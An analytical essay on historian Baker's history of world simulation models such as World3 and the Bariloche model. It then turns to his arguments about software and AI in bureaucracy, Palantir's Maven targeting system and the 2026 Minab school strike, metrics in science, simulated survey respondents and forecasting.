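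The Latin American World Model differs most from World3 in its assumptions. When the Club of Rome presented early results from World3 in Rio de Janeiro, the mostly Latin American audience objected that the crisis had already arrived for two-thirds of the world's people. They also thought halting growth would make existing inequalities permanent. A group at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina then set out to show that a society built around basic needs was materially possible.

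The group divided the world into four regions and assumed that from 1980 each would use its labor and capital to maximize life expectancy. Everyone in a region would receive an equal share of what it produced. The group studied natural resources separately, concluded that no shortage would matter within the period, and left depletion out of the computer model. In the main run, Latin America meets everyone's basic needs by the early 1990s and Africa by 2008, but Asia does not, because its food production cannot keep up with population. In a run that kept existing income distributions, developing countries needed economic growth of 10 to 12% a year to meet the goals in the same time, which the group considered impossible.

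Neither model could have produced the other's main conclusion, because each team had settled the most disputed question before running its model. World3 uses world averages, so dividing income more equally has no effect in it. The Bariloche model has no stock of resources and therefore cannot simulate running out of them.

International organizations used the Bariloche model even though the group was open about its socialist values. The International Labour Organization had an expanded version built for its 1976 World Employment Conference, which adopted basic needs as a major target of development. The conference might well have done so without a computer, but the model gave supporters of the target a calculation to cite. OTA noticed that the group's published conclusions went further than its results. For example, the group wrote that all of humanity could have an adequate standard of living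 in little more than a generation, although in the model runs Asia achieved this only with an effective population policy and considerable aid.

Decades before Baker worked with reconstructions of the old models, the West Berlin group behind GLOBUS, a later world model, set out to rerun them. Its first task was to install World3, the World Integrated Model and the Latin American model on its own computers and check whether it could reproduce their results. The group then organized its own model by country, arguing that national governments could not use results for the whole world or for a region. Ramsauer (2024) reports in *Endogenizing Politics* that the finished model had 8,000 equations and took about 40 people around eight years. This design also fits Baker's thesis, since the group chose it partly for scientific reasons and partly to find an audience.

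### Sustainability and the claim to be first

In his abstract, Baker also credits World3 and similar models with introducing the world to ideas of environmental sustainability and shaping the environmental politics that followed. The stated aim of the 1972 report was indeed to find a world system that was "sustainable without sudden and uncontrollable collapse". But the modelers were not the only influence. Carroll Wilson, who had brought Forrester to the Club of Rome, also organized two scientific studies of pollution and climate in 1970 and 1971. The studies recommended a worldwide network to monitor the environment, and the UN conference in Stockholm approved the idea in 1972 with little discussion. Ramsauer cites the historian Matthias Schmelzer's view that the Club's first report had little lasting influence on concrete policies. The evidence therefore supports Baker's claim better for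 how people talked about growth than for what governments did about it.

The abstract describes the dissertation as the first full account of the field's history. Earlier works had covered parts of that history. Fernando Elichirigoity's *Planet Management* (1999) centers on *The Limits to Growth* and its place in the rise of global thinking. Edwards, in a chapter published in 2000, discussed Forrester's models alongside early computer models of weather and climate, concentrating on the years from 1945 to 1972. Several European historians wrote about world modeling between 2010 and 2017, and the modelers themselves reviewed their first decade in *Groping in the Dark* (1982). Baker's claim is most convincing if "full" refers to the range of groups and countries, because most of the rival models appeared after the period Edwards mainly covers.

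### Tests against later data

Baker asks how the models gained trust, which is a separate question from whether World3 deserved it. Ben Recht, who discusses Baker's work on simulation in notes for a graduate course on forecasting, writes in *Limits to Simulated Growth* (2026) that the doom described in the 1972 report "did not play out".

This is premature as a verdict on the report. The report's first conclusion was that on existing trends growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072, and its runs continue to 2100. Recht has a better case against a literal reading of the standard run. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a guest post on Ugo Bardi's newsletter, puts that run's peak in industrial production at 2010, but world industry did not peak then. However, the team had disclaimed the exact dates in advance, and Warm puts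 the peak at 2025 in the run with double resources.

Researchers who compared World3 with later data have mostly judged it more favorably. Graham Turner found in 2008, and again in 2012, that the standard run fitted the data best. Gaya Herrington then compared data available in 2019 with four scenarios from the 2004 edition of the book. In that edition's version of the standard run, welfare stops rising in about 2020 and collapse begins in about 2030. In *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, which the Club of Rome published in 2021, Herrington reports that the data were close to all four scenarios, though the stable world scenario fitted worst. The closest were the run with double resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a moderate decline.

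Herrington calls this a testament to the model's accuracy. But for several variables the scenarios hardly differ until after 2020, so no one could tell from data up to 2019 which scenario the world was following. A close fit to all four scenarios confirms that population, industry and pollution grew roughly as the team had expected, but many people who expected no collapse would have predicted the same growth.

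Nebel and colleagues went further and used a computer to vary 35 of the model's parameters over many runs, to bring the results closer to about fifty years of data. The overall error fell by 18% compared with the standard run, although the fit became worse for food, resources and human welfare. In the adjusted model, a shortage of resources still causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

Some of the adjusted values are hard to believe. Labor force participation rose from 75% to 102%, and the delay before lasting pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The program was set only to improve the fit, and such values suggest that it was compensating for faults elsewhere in the model or the data. Nebel and colleagues had to use carbon dioxide concentration as a proxy for all pollution, and fossil fuel consumption as a proxy for all nonrenewable resources. They warn that the timing of the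 peak is unreliable for this reason, and that the model's relationships may not hold once a decline begins.

Warm ran the adjusted model again and pointed out that the slump it shows for 2025 or earlier had not happened. He suspected that the COVID-19 pandemic had distorted the recent data. He raised the initial stock of resources by about a fifth, the value that best matched world motor vehicle production, which moves the decline slightly later. Vehicle production is a narrow basis for forecasting the world economy, and anyone can postpone an overdue collapse by adding more resources to the model. Warm concedes that production still fits any of the three resource estimates he compared, and that the choice among them depends on what happens between 2026 and 2028.

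## What Baker argues about AI in government, war and science

Baker's later work turns from models used to advise governments to the software that governments use every day. The first example in the newsletter *Artificial Bureaucracy* is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Baker describes a service center in Atlanta where so many cables crossed the floor that staff walked over them on a raised metal gangway. Magnetic tapes from offices around the country went by air to Washington and then by truck to Martinsburg, West Virginia. A central computer there ran the Individual Master File, the program that processed individuals' tax records. A problem at Martinsburg could stop work in offices across the continent.

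The IRS was still running that program in 2023, almost sixty years after programmers began writing it. Baker blames Congress for underfunding the agency, but also points to how closely the program had become tied to the organization. Job descriptions, union agreements and administrative law were all based on how it worked, so anyone who wanted to replace the code had to understand those too. Baker calls the IRS a "cyborg bureaucracy", a mixture of law, machines, software and clerical labor. One old and badly funded agency can't represent all of government, but its history shows why officials who install a new system often change more than they intended.

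Other writers have made a similar comparison. *AI as social technology* draws on Herbert Simon, who worked on both administration and early AI, and treats AI models, markets and bureaucracies as ways of processing complex information. A companion post, *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, applies the idea to Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government. It argues that people who expect AI to match human abilities in every area tend to picture a bureaucracy as a chain of command whose lower levels fail to carry out orders. If that picture were right, replacing officials with software would lose very little. The post acknowledges that the cuts had many other causes.

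### The argument of "Kill Chain"

"Kill Chain" explains what such a replacement could lose. The title is the military's term for the steps between detecting something and destroying it. Baker starts with discretion, the judgment officials use when they interpret a rule or notice that it does not fit the case. Every organization that runs on written procedure depends on discretion, but admitting this would weaken its authority, which rests on appearing to follow rules. Officials therefore have to use judgment while seeming only to apply the procedure. Baker calls this the "bureaucratic double bind".

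Nobody writes the judgment down, because the organization can't acknowledge it. Engineers who turn the written procedure into software therefore leave the judgment out, and managers looking for savings see only meetings and delays. Baker's main example of this attitude is Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, who admires bee swarms because scouts pass on what they know without weekly reports or presentations. Baker replies that those meetings gave people a chance to notice that a category no longer fitted.

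The software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. Google gave up the contract after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it, and Palantir took over. Operators used to copy information among eight or nine separate systems, which Maven combined behind one interface. An operator can now turn a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks. The detection then moves through on-screen columns that represent stages of the decision, and the software ranks the available weapons for an officer to choose from.

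About 2,000 people worked on targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Baker, twenty soldiers using Maven handled the same volume of work in a series of Army exercises. By 2024 the goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If twenty people share the work, each has 72 seconds per decision.

These figures come from exercises and a stated goal, so they are weak evidence of the pace of a real war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 in the first month. That is an average of about 42 an hour on the first day and 18 an hour over the month. One strike can require several decisions, and officers presumably reject some targets, so the strike rate isn't the same as the rate of decisions.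 Still, none of these figures establishes that anyone in this war had only 72 seconds to consider a target.

Baker's historical cases are a better test of the argument. In the late 1960s the US military scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through the jungle to South Vietnam. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The sensors could not distinguish a truck from an ox cart, and the North Vietnamese fooled them with recordings of engines. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. According to the CIA, the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam.

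Baker concludes that the system's own output was the only measure of its success. This slightly overstates the case, because the CIA checked the figures and reconnaissance flights failed to find the wrecks. The Air Force had this outside evidence but discounted it. Some of its personnel joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" must have consumed the missing vehicles.

The best evidence that slowness can help comes from the command center for the air war over Iraq in 2003. British officers led some of the shifts there, and a study by an American lieutenant colonel, John Fyfe, found that they stopped more often to reconsider the risks. Their shifts had no friendly fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. But the officers also worked under stricter rules about what they could attack, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from their judgment.

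The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is more awkward for Baker, because it happened long before Maven, in a process with plenty of people and paperwork. CIA analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav government office, estimated its position from three outdated maps, and picked a building 440 meters away from it. Later reviewers relied on the earlier ones, so each approval repeated the first mistake while seeming to confirm the target. On the night of the strike an analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts, but he couldn't say exactly what was wrong, and the strike went ahead. Having people in the process evidently doesn't prevent such mistakes if none of them has the time or standing to act on a doubt.

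### What went wrong at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Baker says the strike killed between 175 and 180 people. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Baker says nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013, although the school appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings. He thinks the pace of a thousand decisions an hour meant nobody was going to search for it.

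The pace of the war may explain why the last review missed the mistake, but not why earlier reviews did. Albergotti (2026) interviewed former military officials for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and they thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the United States compiled over decades. Military lawyers could scrutinize that list, and reviewers would normally check a target again in the last day or two before a strike. The error therefore survived years of the slower, human process that Baker defends.

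In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources described alerts in the targeting platform that told staff to recheck old intelligence. According to the report, officials ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency". If this is right, people overrode a warning from the software, which is the opposite of what Baker's argument would suggest. But it does fit his wider complaint that commanders had come to treat deliberation as delay.

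EconoTimes also summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the Pentagon hired about 166 people from 2022 to reduce civilian harm, then eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The people who might have noticed the error were removed by an open political decision rather than overlooked by engineers.

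Crootof and Baker both want to hold officials responsible, but Crootof gives the technology a larger role. People tend to defer to a machine's conclusion even when their job is to check it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had marked the plane as a fighter jet, though the crew had data that contradicted the label. All these accounts of Minab rely partly on anonymous sources, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

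The accounts also imply different remedies. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Baker's argument is compatible with using a program to look for mistakes, provided that someone has time to act on what it finds. However, in *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm.

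### Whether Claude mattered

Much of the early coverage asked whether Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, had picked the school. Baker calls this question a distraction. He argues that the AI that matters in Maven is computer vision and software that combines data from different sensors, both of which are older than large language models. Palantir added language models only in late 2024, to summarize documents and answer questions. Baker also notes that the Pentagon signed a replacement contract with OpenAI within hours of blacklisting Anthropic. This last point proves little, since the Pentagon could switch suppliers and still depend on language models.

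Reports differ on what Claude did. The Washington Post wrote that "Maven, powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarizes documents.

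The Post credits the two programs together and doesn't specify which of them ranked the targets. If Claude helped, then Baker's claim that the language model "was never what mattered" is too strong, because a ranking influences which targets officers examine first and how carefully they treat the rest. Defense One (2026) raises a related concern, that the Pentagon's push to deploy AI faster could overwhelm its planners' ability to validate data. Baker's claim is better supported in the case of Minab itself, because none of these reports traces the false entry to Claude, and any person or program ranking that list would have started from a record that listed the school as a military site.

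O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who says that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Baker makes much the same point about the Second World War, when analysts calculated how many working hours the enemy lost per ton of bombs and thought less and less about what the bombing was for.

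### Language models in a science that runs on metrics

"Context Widows" is also about confusing a measure with a purpose. Baker asks what scientific institutions already reward, and thinks the usual debate over whether language models can "do science" starts in the wrong place. Universities reward papers, and language models help people write more of them. In Artificial Bureaucracy, Baker describes the models as "intensifiers" of a system that already judged researchers by citation counts.

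Baker takes the explanation from the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1940 described "goal displacement", in which an organization's means become its ends. This resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, but the two lead to different remedies. Suppose a university promotes biologists by counting their papers, and they respond by splitting each study into three. Someone who thinks of Goodhart will look for a better measure, perhaps one that gives less weight to short papers, while someone who thinks of Merton will ask why the university needs a number at all. If its committees have only a few minutes for each candidate, they will rely on any number they get, and biologists will choose projects that raise it.

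At a 1974 conference, Merton warned Eugene Garfield, whose company sold citation data, about goal displacement. But Merton also sat on the company's board of advisors, and he reassured Garfield that mass use of the data for appointments and promotions was "not in the cards".

Baker offers stronger evidence that scientific publishing was already in trouble than that AI has made it worse. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles linked to compromised peer review and to paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. Paper mills were busy before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which supports Baker's view that language models arrived in a damaged system but doesn't show how much worse they have made it. Baker's clearest AI case is a 2024 paper that contained absurd AI-generated pictures of a rat. The journal retracted the paper within 72 hours.

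Baker accepts that some researchers use language models to explore ideas or connect distant fields, but only in "local pockets". His argument probably holds better in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a computer can check a suitably written proof without knowing the author's reputation or citation count, so a model that finds a new proof adds to knowledge regardless of what universities reward. Testing a claim in biology usually requires another experiment, so a model can produce plausible papers much faster than anyone can test them.

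Baker's question about institutions applies even to mathematics. If departments hire people for the number of theorems they prove, that number will be much less informative once theorems are easy to produce, and someone will have to decide what to reward instead.

### Simulated respondents and scored forecasts

Ben Recht draws the most direct link between Baker's history of simulation and language models. In his November 2026 course notes, which also discuss *The Limits to Growth*, he applies Baker's 2017 article on interactivity to "silicon sampling", in which researchers ask a language model to answer questions as if it were, for example, a plumber or a schoolteacher.

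Recht doesn't object to using these answers to train a system that people then test. A company might use them to build a program that recommends products, and try it on real customers. If the program works, it doesn't matter whether the imaginary plumber resembles a real one. He sees a problem when researchers treat the answers as knowledge of what plumbers think. They can question the model for hours, get plausible replies and come to trust it, much as Forrester's readers trusted a model whose settings they could change. Recht calls this the same seductive loop that Baker described.

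The comparison is fair, though simulated respondents are easier to check than a simulated world, because researchers can put the same questions to real people within weeks. Even if the simulated answers matched the real ones on familiar questions, that would be weak evidence that they would match on a new one. The model's training data may include many old surveys on rent control but none on a rent law that a city proposed last month.

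Other people have applied Forrester's method to AI. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, a 2026 project, simulates the feedback loops among AI capabilities, public harm and regulation. As with the model city, running it cannot show whether its assumptions are true.

AI forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people and programs estimate the chances of future events, face a much stricter test. Many of the questions have answers within months. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores better than one who gave it 60% if the event happens, and worse if it doesn't. Luck affects a forecaster's overall score less as the number of questions grows.

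A high score is a better reason for trust than an impressive screen or a long list of equations. World3's builders had to wait decades to test it, and even then they could compare it with only one world. But a good record over a few months is weak evidence that a forecast for 2070 is accurate, because far more can change by then, in ways that no past question covered.

It also doesn't settle the kind of question Forrester asked. Recht observes that statistical prediction mostly assumes the future will resemble the past, while a simulation can explore a different policy. Suppose an AI system predicts that a city will have more jobs in ten years if it demolishes cheap housing. If the city leaves the housing alone, nobody can score the prediction. If it demolishes the housing and gains jobs, it might have gained them anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare cities that made different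 choices and follow them for years.
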